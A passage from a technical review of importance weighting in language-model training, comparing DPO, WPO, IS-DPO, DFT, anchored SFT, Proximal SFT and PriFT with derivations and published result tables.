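| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

PPO scored 0% with the sampler that never received updates. The denominator of its importance ratio came from the trainer's policy just before each batch, not from the policy that wrote the responses, so the ratio didn't include the lag.

With Qwen3-1.7B, truncated token ratios kept training close to the run without lag until update 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the batch. Final accuracy was 0.5%, compared with 33.4% for the untrained model. Li and colleagues therefore built a method that combines clipped ratios with score centring and sends the sampler new parameters whenever the effective sample size falls below half the batch. This method reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% without lag, and each run refreshed the sampler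 only once in 40 updates.

Without the refresh, two of the three runs ended below the untrained model, although the policy still looked normal on the old sampler's responses. When they collapsed, about 90% of the policy's KL divergence from its initial state came from tokens that the initial model had given a probability below 0.1%. The old responses almost never contained those tokens, so the trainer needed new samples.

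## Weighting preference pairs by the current policy

In reinforcement learning, a developer can replace stale responses by sampling new ones. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead trains the policy on stored preference pairs, often generated by other models, so the data may differ from the policy's own responses from the first step. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) is designed to reduce this mismatch by giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to generate. It recomputes the weights at every step.

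### The changing factor in DPO's gradient

For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, DPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The margin $m$ is the difference between the two responses' scores. Differentiating the loss gives

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

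Even ordinary DPO therefore contains a recomputed weight, $\sigma(-m)$. It starts at 0.5, when the policy equals the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.27 once training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities by 10 nats, and to 0.05 at 30 nats. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that the model can degenerate without this factor. Training then pushes one response up and the other down with constant weight, much like the fixed positive and negative weights in the code models that collapsed.

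The factor is part of the exact gradient of a fixed loss, so it needs no stop-gradient. It depends on how well the policy ranks the pair, not on how likely the policy is to generate the two responses, so it doesn't correct for policy drift.

If 73% of people prefer one response, the loss for that pair is lowest at $m = 1$, whatever the pair's weight. As in regression, an extra weight therefore changes the result only when the model can't fit every pair, when data are scarce or when training stops early.

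### How WPO arrives at its weight

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, derived the weight from an imagined procedure:

1. Pick a prompt at random from the dataset.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy.
3. Keep the pair, with its label, if the dataset contains it. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat this many times and train on the kept pairs with DPO.

Each stored pair would then appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. This is infeasible in practice because a policy almost never reproduces a long stored response word for word. Multiplying each stored pair's loss by that product has the same effect on average.

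The product of the token probabilities is too small, and varies too much between responses, to use directly as a weight. A 200-token response with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about $10^{-60}$. WPO therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.5 in this example. Like GSPO's geometric mean of the token ratios, this mean removes most of the differences between the weights.

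The policy is also more confident on some prompts than on others, so even its own responses get unequal weights. Zhou and colleagues wanted all of these responses to have a weight near 1 and tested two corrections. *Greedy alignment* divides each token's probability by that of the most likely token at the same position. *Sampled alignment* divides it by $\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$, the average probability of a token drawn from the policy. The table shows the typical weight of a long response sampled from the policy, assuming the token distribution is the same at every position.

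| Probabilities of the possible next tokens | No correction | Greedy alignment | Sampled alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Without a correction, the response from the more confident context has twice the weight of the other. Sampled alignment, which is WPO's default, nearly removes the difference.

WPO applies a stop-gradient to the weight, so the optimizer can't reduce the loss simply by making both responses less probable.

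### Results with 2024 models

Zhou and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a set of 63,000 preference pairs written by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They also built a hybrid dataset by sampling five responses per prompt from the initial policy and adding one from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. An automatic judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, adjusting for length. The DPO and WPO figures are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points.

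| Model and data | Before training on pairs | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, other models' responses | 9.5% | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, other models' responses | 26.0% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral-7B, hybrid data | 9.5% | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, hybrid data | 26.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |

On hybrid data, the gain from weighting shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6 for Llama but stayed at about 4 for Mistral. One would expect a smaller gain for both, because hybrid data already resemble the policy's responses. Changing the data helped far more than changing the weights. With either model, DPO on hybrid data beat WPO on other models' responses by more than 10 points.

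The improvement didn't extend to standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. WPO's average over six such tests was slightly below DPO's in all four settings. On grade-school mathematics, Llama trained on hybrid data scored 66.7% with WPO and 75.1% with DPO.

The alignment corrections account for a good part of the gain. For Mistral trained on other models' responses, WPO reached 22.0% without a correction, 23.0% with greedy alignment and 24.4% with sampled alignment. When Zhou and colleagues weighted each pair by only its rejected response, WPO generally did about as well as with the full product. Weighting by only the preferred response did worse than DPO in most settings. WPO's benefit seems to come mainly from giving less weight to pushing down responses that the policy wouldn't generate anyway.

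The win rate also rose when the weights were added to other preference losses. It went from 25.0% to 29.4% with IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and from 14.9% to 21.1% with KTO, which doesn't need paired responses. The KTO baseline was a model released by that method's developers, so differences in training may explain some of the KTO gain.

### The missing denominator

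WPO's weight keeps only the numerator of the importance ratio. Ackermann and colleagues use the full ratio in their reward-model correction, and they point out that WPO's weight is correct only if the policy that collected the data gave every response the same probability.

Suppose a prompt has two one-token answers, A and B, and the data-collecting policy produced A 90% of the time. Correct weights should make the weighted proportions of A and B in the stored data match their probabilities under the current policy.

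| Current policy's mix of A and B | Stored answers after importance weighting | Stored answers after WPO weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% | 99% and 1% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 90% and 10% |
| 10% and 90% | 10% and 90% | 50% and 50% |

In the first row, the policy hasn't changed and the data need no correction, but WPO still favours A. In the second, the policy has changed, but WPO leaves the data unchanged. The weighted data are always distributed in proportion to the product of the two policies' probabilities. The alignment corrections don't help, because they divide both answers' weights by the same number.

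The imagined resampling hides this problem because it counts every stored pair once. The stored responses came from the data-collecting policy, so the kinds it generated most often remain overrepresented.

Developers often can't compute the denominator. For example, UltraFeedback mixes responses from many models, and outsiders can't obtain GPT-4's probability for a given text. Ackermann and colleagues call WPO's weight a reasonable heuristic in such cases. They concede that it consistently improved on DPO in their experiments, but their results show WPO with a higher win rate than DPO in three of six settings and a lower one in the other three. They used the version of WPO without alignment corrections, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

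Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, put the denominator back. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

up to a cap. They also give a reason for wanting pairs that represent the current policy. Near the starting point, DPO's loss contains a term proportional to the squared difference between the two log ratios. If the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of this term matches that of a KL penalty, which holds the policy near the reference. If the pairs come from the reference, the match breaks down as the policy drifts, and the term can push up responses that are missing from the data.

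When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on summarization with weak regularization ($\beta = 0.01$), DPO and most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse, while IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's responses to the dataset's preferred responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. The main experiments did not compare IS-DPO with WPO. In the UltraFeedback runs, the importance weights also had the wrong denominator, because the reference model hadn't written the responses.

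### How the weight changes during training

DPO usually lowers the probability of the rejected response, which also lowers the pair's WPO weight. Take two 100-token responses that start with a typical token probability of 0.5, and let $\beta = 0.01$. Without alignment corrections, the pair's weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If training lowers the rejected response's token probability to 0.1 and leaves the other unchanged, the weight falls to 0.05. The factor by which DPO scales the pair's gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.17, a third of its initial value. WPO multiplies this factor by the pair's weight, so its overall scaling falls to a fifteenth of its initial value.

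This loop slows itself down, unlike one in which a response gains weight as it becomes more probable. The slowing is useful here because the policy has already learned the pair and rarely writes the rejected response. Making that response even less likely could move probability to responses that nobody has judged. In a five-epoch run by Zhou and colleagues, DPO's performance fell sharply after the second epoch while WPO's remained steady. However, Ackermann and colleagues found that both methods got worse with longer training.

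The weight can also fall before the policy has learned the pair. If other training examples lower both responses' token probabilities from 0.5 to 0.1, the margin is still zero and DPO's factor is still 0.5. But the WPO weight drops from 0.25 to 0.01, so the pair loses 96% of its influence. A pair can also start with a low weight because its preferred response shows something the policy can't yet do, or because its rejected response is a rare but serious mistake. In both cases, WPO gives little weight to information that the policy may need.

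In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) measured how far these probabilities fall. They trained CosyVoice, a model that produces speech as a sequence of tokens, to prefer real recordings to its own initial output. The table shows the average change in log-probability for fixed examples of each kind and the share of words that a speech recognizer got wrong. That share was 3.9% before training.

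| Method and $\beta$ | Recordings, nats per token | Model's initial output, nats per token | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 0.1 | −0.35 | −1.45 | 4.6% |
| WPO, 0.1 | −0.30 | −1.19 | 4.8% |
| DPO, 0.01 | −3.47 | −22.30 | 29.8% |
| WPO, 0.01 | −3.47 | −8.45 | 25.6% |

Both probabilities fell in every run. Without alignment corrections, changes of this size would reduce a typical pair's WPO weight to 23% of its initial value at $\beta = 0.1$ and to less than a hundred-thousandth at $\beta = 0.01$. At 0.01, WPO lowered the probability of the model's initial output much less than DPO did, as expected from damping, but the speech was still very poor. One possible reason is that optimizers such as Adam divide each gradient by its recent size, so if all the weights shrink together, the training steps shrink much less.

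In IS-DPO, the importance ratios also fall during training, so fewer and fewer pairs affect the policy. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a form of early stopping, which held the policy at about 30 nats from the reference in their summarization runs. The ratio must average exactly 1 over all the responses that the reference could generate, so an average far below 1 over the stored responses means that much of the current policy's probability has moved to responses outside the dataset. Training then slows because the stored pairs have little weight, whether or not the policy has learned what it should.

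No published experiment appears to have tested WPO with its weights frozen at their starting values. Vu and colleagues used a pair weight that stayed fixed within each training phase, but it compares the preferred response's probability with that of the policy's own output, so their results don't show how WPO would perform with frozen weights. If the reference model generated the responses, every IS-DPO ratio starts at 1, so freezing the ratios gives ordinary DPO. WPO's weights, however, are unequal from the start, so some of its gain over DPO could come from giving unfamiliar pairs less weight at the outset, which fixed weights would do just as well.

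### Comparisons with fresh pairs

Vu and colleagues also ran one of the most recent comparisons of WPO and DPO, using two speech models, two sources of preferred speech and two test sets. At $\beta = 0.1$, WPO had fewer word errors than DPO in three of the eight comparisons and more in the other five. These were single runs with mostly small differences, but they give little reason to expect WPO's 2024 gains in every setting.

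Sampling new pairs during training has produced much larger gains. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the sampler's parameters. In the offline runs, the initial model generated all the responses. They trained separate models for chat and mathematics, using a reward model to score the chat responses and a program to check the mathematics answers.

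| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard (chat) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 32.0% | 47.4% |
| DPO, initial model's responses | 53.2% | 39.4% | 53.7% |
| DPO, sampler refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| DPO, sampler refreshed every update | 83.1% | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| GRPO, sampler refreshed every update | 75.2% | 59.1% | 58.1% |

A second judge, GPT-4o, gave lower win rates on AlpacaEval 2 but showed a similar pattern, with 38.3% for offline DPO and 60.1% for DPO with the sampler refreshed at every update. In mathematics, refreshing the sampler every 100 updates gave 58.9%, as good as refreshing it at every update. Some runs also updated DPO's reference along with the sampler, so part of the gain may come from the moving reference. Moving the reference helped reward-model training even without reweighting.

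These experiments didn't include WPO, which needs only the stored pairs, whereas fresh responses need a scorer. A scorer trained on a large outside dataset brings in information that the stored pairs lack. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that a preference model trained on the same pairs can't add information to them. Even with such a model, repeated rounds of DPO have beaten offline DPO, and the paper suggests that having an explicit preference model explains part of the advantage.

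A policy's own responses aren't always better training data than other models' responses. When Zhou and colleagues trained with WPO, Llama-3 did better on responses from its own initial policy, but Mistral did slightly worse, probably because its own responses were poorer. A mixture worked best for both models. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that relying too heavily on the policy's own responses can make training unstable.

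New responses also need new preference judgments. Vu and colleagues trained CosyVoice in two phases and, before the second, replaced the rejected responses with the improved model's output. They labelled this output as worse than the expert speech without comparing the two. The word error rate then rose by about 1 percentage point with both DPO and WPO. The cause is uncertain because the second phase also changed the preferred responses and reset the optimizer, but the labels trained the model to avoid its own improved speech.

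## Token weights computed from the model being trained

WPO weights whole preference pairs by their probability under the current policy. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to individual tokens in ordinary demonstrations. Its method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability of that token, with a stop-gradient on the probability. DFT needs no preference labels, rewards or second model, and changes only one line of code.

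### SFT read as reinforcement learning

A policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning, averages $r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the model, where $r$ is the reward. SFT instead uses the gradient for one stored demonstration, $y^*$. The importance-weighting identity turns one into the other:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

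On this reading, the model gets a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, and SFT multiplies the reward by $1/\pi_\theta$. For a demonstration with probability 0.001, this factor is 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that such factors make the updates too large and lead the model to overfit rare demonstrations. Multiplying by $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ cancels the factor and leaves a reward of 1 for every demonstration.

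But the large factor only makes up for how rarely the model would sample the demonstration. At a probability of 0.001, the model would produce it about once in 1,000 draws, and multiplying that one gradient by 1,000 gives the same average as using the demonstration once with a weight of 1. SFT never makes these draws, so it doesn't have the high variance that *GFT* (2026) also attributes to it. The derivation is a reason to try the weight, but it doesn't show that SFT needs one. Wu and colleagues also suggest a simpler reason, which is that tokens the model can hardly predict are more likely to be noise.

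DFT gives each token its own weight, although the derivation has one weight per response. The probability of a whole response is so small that weighting the loss by it leaves training with almost no effect. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, response-level weights gave an accuracy of 15.8%, about the same as the untrained model's 15.9%. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.2%, and token weights gave 31.6%.

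### Gains in mathematics and a comparison with iw-SFT

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) starts from the lower bound on expected reward that also motivates reward-weighted SFT. This bound loosens as the policy drifts. The paper's method, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), tightens it by weighting the loss with a ratio of probabilities. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the token version of this weight as $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, limited to between 0.2 and 1.8.

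DFT gives unfamiliar tokens much less weight than iw-SFT does. If the reference is the initial model, a token that starts at 1% probability has an iw-SFT weight of 1 and a DFT weight of 0.01. If training raises its probability to 10%, the iw-SFT weight is capped at 1.8 and the DFT weight rises to 0.1. iw-SFT therefore starts out as ordinary SFT, and no token has more than nine times the weight of another.

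Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows mean accuracy on five benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Model | Before training | SFT | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 6.9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 30.3% | 31.6% |
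| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 39.6% | 37.2% |

DFT beat SFT on all five models and iw-SFT on four. Its lead over iw-SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is too small to be strong evidence that it is better there, since Wu and colleagues report a different DFT score for that model, 30.7%, in another comparison. DFT also needs much less time and memory than iw-SFT. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports 8.3 hours and 100 GB for iw-SFT, and about half an hour and 39 GB each for DFT and SFT.

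DFT also outperformed SFT when the training data came from the model itself. Wu and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 100,000 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before fine-tuning it, and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. SFT on these answers reached 24.0% and DFT 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO, which samples new answers throughout training. In programming, DFT raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average over several languages from 57.8% to 62.3%, while SFT left it at 57.6%.

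### Sharpening over complete rounds

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, work out where repeated reweighting leads. Take one context, meaning a prompt and the start of a response, and let $d(v)$ be the share of the data in which token $v$ comes next. In round $k$, the developer computes the weights from the current model $p_k$, freezes them, and trains until the loss

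$$-\sum_v d(v)\,p_k(v)\,\log p(v)$$

reaches its minimum. By the sampler-times-weight rule, the minimum is the distribution proportional to $d(v)\,p_k(v)$. Every round therefore multiplies the model's distribution by the data distribution once more, and after $k$ rounds

$$p_k(v) \propto p_0(v)\,d(v)^k.$$

Suppose two tokens can follow a context, and the data contain them in the ratio 60 to 40. Each round multiplies the odds of the more common token by 1.5.

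| Complete rounds | More common token, starting at 50% | More common token, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 45.8% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 86.5% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

Ordinary SFT would converge to 60% from either starting point. Under repeated reweighting, the probability of the most common token approaches 100%, if no other token is equally common and the initial model gives it a nonzero probability. Repeated reward-weighted regression sharpens the distribution in the same way, but uses an exponential of the reward instead of the frequency in the data.

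The formula assumes that the model reaches each round's optimum before the weights change. DFT instead recomputes the weights after every gradient step, and one step moves the model only a small part of the way to the current optimum. Hu and colleagues state the assumption but call each round an optimization step, which could suggest that ten gradient steps are enough to turn 60/40 into 98/2. Their mathematics runs had 301 steps, which amount to far fewer than 301 complete rounds.

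### A moving target or a fixed objective

The stop-gradient identity gives a second description of the same method, in which DFT maximizes

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{data}}\Big[\sum_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

This objective is the expected number of demonstrated tokens the model would match if it sampled one token at each position of the demonstration. Its definition doesn't refer to the current model, so it stays the same throughout training.

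In the 60/40 example, if the model assigns probability $p$ to the more common token, the objective is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$. This is linear and increases with $p$, so the best policy always picks the more common token. The next table shows the average push on that token's log-odds, which is $0.6 - p$ under SFT and $0.2\,p(1-p)$ under DFT.

| Current probability of the more common token | SFT | DFT |
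|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.048 |
| 90% | −0.30 | 0.018 |

Hu and colleagues describe the training signal as moving and self-reinforcing. The distribution that best fits the weighted data moves at every step, but the objective is fixed, so "moving target" is a misleading name for the whole process. Recomputing the weights keeps the objective fixed, and freezing them would turn DFT into a weighted log-likelihood with a different optimum. The convergence condition for retraining loops doesn't help here, because the loop already has a point where it can settle, and the problem is that the model loses all variety there.

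"Self-reinforcing" is a better description, because DFT's push contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is tiny for improbable tokens. This factor also makes sharpening slower than the formula for complete rounds implies. If training adjusts only the log-odds, in very small steps, getting from 50% to 98.3% takes 40 times as long as getting from 50% to 60%, compared with ten times as long in complete rounds.

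DFT slows learning most for facts that are new to the model. If 90% of the relevant demonstrations state a fact to which the model gives a probability of 0.1%, and there is one alternative, DFT takes about 140 times as long as SFT to bring the fact to 50% with the same small steps. Wu and colleagues found a corresponding failure on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries people typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

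Most contexts in long demonstrations occur only once, so the single token that follows is also the most common one, and SFT and DFT have the same optimum. Sharpening matters where the model makes similar predictions in similar contexts but the data continue them differently. Wu and colleagues found that DFT moved the probabilities of training tokens towards both extremes, and that the least probable tokens were often commas and words such as "the" and "let", which appear where a writer usually has several acceptable options.

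### Signs of sharpening in trained models

Wu and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of 1, which draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Long solutions then fail easily, because one improbable token can derail them. Any method that sharpens the distribution therefore gains some accuracy simply by making such tokens rarer. Lowering the temperature would have a similar effect without training.

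Hu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens. DFT's lead over SFT was 3.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 2.1 on the 7B version, compared with 13.6 and 13.5 in the original tests by Wu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also trained on only 10,000 examples with a lower learning rate, so the sampling may not explain the whole difference. But the untrained 7B model scored 33.7% with their settings and 21.3% in the original tests, which shows how much the sampling matters.

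They sampled eight answers per problem and recorded the mean accuracy (Avg@8) and the share of problems with at least one correct answer (Pass@8).

| Model | Avg@8, SFT | Avg@8, DFT | Pass@8, SFT | Pass@8, DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 26.0% | 29.6% | 50.6% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.9% | 35.9% | 57.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.9% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.4% | 42.1% | 56.3% | 58.5% |

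With the first three models, DFT gave more correct answers on average than SFT but solved fewer problems in eight attempts, as one would expect if the eight answers had become more alike. With Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT beat SFT on both measures, but the model scored higher before fine-tuning than after either method, at 42.7% on average and 63.3% in eight attempts. Direct measurements during training also showed that DFT concentrated probability on the top token and moved further from the initial model than SFT did.

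The strongest evidence against DFT comes from training on long reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long chains of reasoning and often checks its steps. On the AIME 2024 competition, SFT raised accuracy from 11.3% to 22.1% and iw-SFT raised it to 17.6%, while DFT lowered it to 10.7%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 66.1% to 54.5% with DFT and to 63.1% with SFT.

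Wu and colleagues had found the opposite on the same collection of solutions, where DFT averaged 38.2% and SFT 29.2%. They used a smaller model specialized for mathematics and limited training inputs to 2,048 tokens and test answers to 4,096, so their experiments may have barely tested long reasoning. Zhu and colleagues allowed about 10,000 tokens for each. When they trained with their own method, the tokens whose probabilities grew fastest included "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of long reasoning. DFT gives such words little weight if they start out improbable.

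### Anchored SFT

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* attributes DFT's failures to policy drift. As training raises the probability of some demonstrations, they take up more of the total weight, the effective sample size falls, and the model learns from a shrinking part of the data. The proposed remedy is a KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big],$$

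where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the frozen initial model and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The penalty is heaviest when the policy gives very little probability to tokens that are likely under the initial model. In the 60/40 example, starting from 50%, training now settles with the more common token at 89% and keeps some probability on the other.

The paper also claims to prove that DFT's lower bound on expected reward is tighter than SFT's whenever the demonstrations have unequal probabilities. The proof omits constants that differ between the two bounds. With its constants included, the SFT bound is exact when the policy still equals the one that collected the data, so no valid bound can be tighter at that point.

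The experiments are more convincing than this theorem. They include SFT with the same kind of KL penalty, which separates the effect of the penalty from that of the weights. The table shows average accuracy on three medical tests with Llama-2-7B and on five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
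|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 31.4% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| SFT | 33.4% | 35.7% | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0% | 31.9% | 16.8% | 19.2% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 38.1% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| Anchored SFT | 42.0% | 40.0% | 28.8% | 30.5% |

In mathematics, the token weights produced most of the gain. Adding the anchoring penalty raised the score by 1 point at 10,000 examples and 4.5 points at 100,000, but at 30,000 DFT alone scored slightly higher. On the medical tests with 10,000 examples, neither the weights nor the penalty helped alone, but together they beat SFT by almost 9 points.

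Drift doesn't fully explain the medical results. DFT scored below the untrained model with the smaller training set but above SFT with ten times as many examples, even though the tenfold increase in updates allowed more drift. The penalty also can't directly help the model learn unfamiliar facts, because its gradient is zero at the start and afterwards pulls the policy back towards the initial model. The largest gain at 10,000 examples, from 30.5% to 46.4%, was on medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test that wasn't the source of the training data. Anchored SFT may mostly have improved Llama-2's use of information it had already learned.

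Anchored SFT has less to offer a stronger model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.3% on the medical tests before training, 60.0% after SFT, 45.7% after DFT and 65.9% after anchored SFT, so anchoring mainly kept training from lowering the score. Some baselines also look unreliable. SFT lowered Qwen2.5-72B's score from 72.9% to 33.8%, and the DFT result of 29.2% for Llama-2-7B appears as 26.0% in another of the paper's tables. Anchored SFT's lead at 10,000 examples is still larger than these discrepancies.

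In Hu and colleagues' tests, anchoring recovered much of the variety that DFT had lost. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Pass@8 rose from 49.8% to 56.0%, close to SFT's 57.5%, and Avg@8 rose from 35.9% to 36.5%. The second model increases memory use from 39 to 88 GB and training time by 24%.

Zhu and colleagues instead measure drift from a recent copy of the policy. Their Proximal SFT weights a token by its current probability divided by its probability under the copy, and stops training on the token once this ratio exceeds 1.28. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.28% until they refresh the copy. Each new copy allows another increase of the same proportion, and 19 such increases are enough to bring the token close to 100%. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 13.0% when they never refreshed the copy, 19.4% when they refreshed it every eight steps, and 22.5% when they refreshed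 it every four, although some of these runs also differed in batch size.

Proximal SFT with a refresh every eight steps also kept 73.0% accuracy on an instruction-following test, compared with 54.4% for SFT. Much of that advantage came from smaller updates. SFT with a quarter of the learning rate scored 68.9% on the same test and 21.3% on AIME.

### Anchored SFT in a 744-billion-parameter model

*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published use of anchored SFT. The company Writer trained GLM-5.2, an open model, to use software tools over many steps. The model has 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of which are active for any token. Writer trained it for one epoch on a small set of machine-written task records, with a very low learning rate and a penalty strength of 0.1.

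Their penalty differs from the original. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, while Du and colleagues look only at the demonstrated token. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for that token, the penalty is $0.1\,(r - 1 - \log r)$. Adding the DFT term gives a push on the token's log-probability of

$$p - 0.1\left(1 - \frac{p_0}{p}\right),$$

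where $p_0$ is its initial probability. If only its own loss moved it, a token that starts at 1% would stop at about 1.1%, whereas one that starts above 2.5% could keep rising. Under the original penalty with $\lambda = 0.05$, the 1% token could reach about 95%. The Palmyra version thus adds to DFT's neglect of unfamiliar tokens, which may matter little when the aim is to refine abilities the model already has.

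The report doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring. Writer's team compared SFT and anchored SFT in twelve development runs, but the report gives no scores for them. The runs with a weaker penalty also used a higher learning rate, and the final model used a new base model and optimizer. Palmyra x6 beat Writer's previous default model on all six published benchmarks. The benchmarks also include other companies' models, but not GLM-5.2 itself or a version trained with plain SFT.

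Du and colleagues compare Palmyra x6 with GLM-5.2 on truthfulness and safety. Palmyra x6 scored 80.6% on TruthfulQA, and GLM-5.2 scored 81.5%. On 500 requests for dangerous help, given without a system message, Palmyra x6 had a safety score of 55.4 and GLM-5.2 had 58.4. Palmyra x6 evidently stayed close to its starting point on both measures, but a single epoch on a small dataset at such a low learning rate might have kept it there even without an anchor.

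## The same token weights computed from a frozen model

DFT weights each demonstrated token by its probability under the model being trained, so the weights change at every step. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule but takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the initial model. This is the only difference between the two methods, so comparing them is the most direct test of what recomputing the weights does.

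Freezing the weights also adds little overhead. One pass of the initial model over the data produces them all, which adds about 17% to the computation of a two-epoch run. The trainer stores one number per token and, unlike anchored SFT, doesn't need a second model in memory.

### Five weighting rules on medical questions

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions. They tried five token-weighting rules, computing the statistics for each from the current model and then from the initial one. Two of the rules use entropy, which is high where a model spreads probability across many possible next tokens. The table shows average accuracy on three medical tests. The model scored 31.4% before fine-tuning and 33.4% after ordinary SFT.

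| Rule | Current model | Initial model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each token by its probability | 29.6% | 35.8% |
| Train on the more probable half of the tokens | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| Train on the less probable half | 33.8% | 35.7% |
| Train on the higher-entropy half | 31.0% | 33.9% |
| Train on the lower-entropy half | 24.3% | 27.4% |

The initial model's statistics gave better results under every rule. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "prior support", meaning that tokens to which the initial model already gives high probability disturb its existing knowledge less. The results in the table fit that explanation poorly, because training on only the less probable half of the tokens worked about as well as weighting tokens by their probability, and 5 points better than training on the more probable half. On these questions, freezing the statistics seems to have mattered more than favouring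 probable tokens.

### How far the recomputed weights move

Wang and colleagues measured how quickly DFT's weights depart from their starting values by tracking the probabilities of the response tokens in 64 held-out examples during a DFT run on the same data. The correlation between current and initial probabilities fell to about 0.8, and their average absolute difference rose to about 0.18, mostly early in training.

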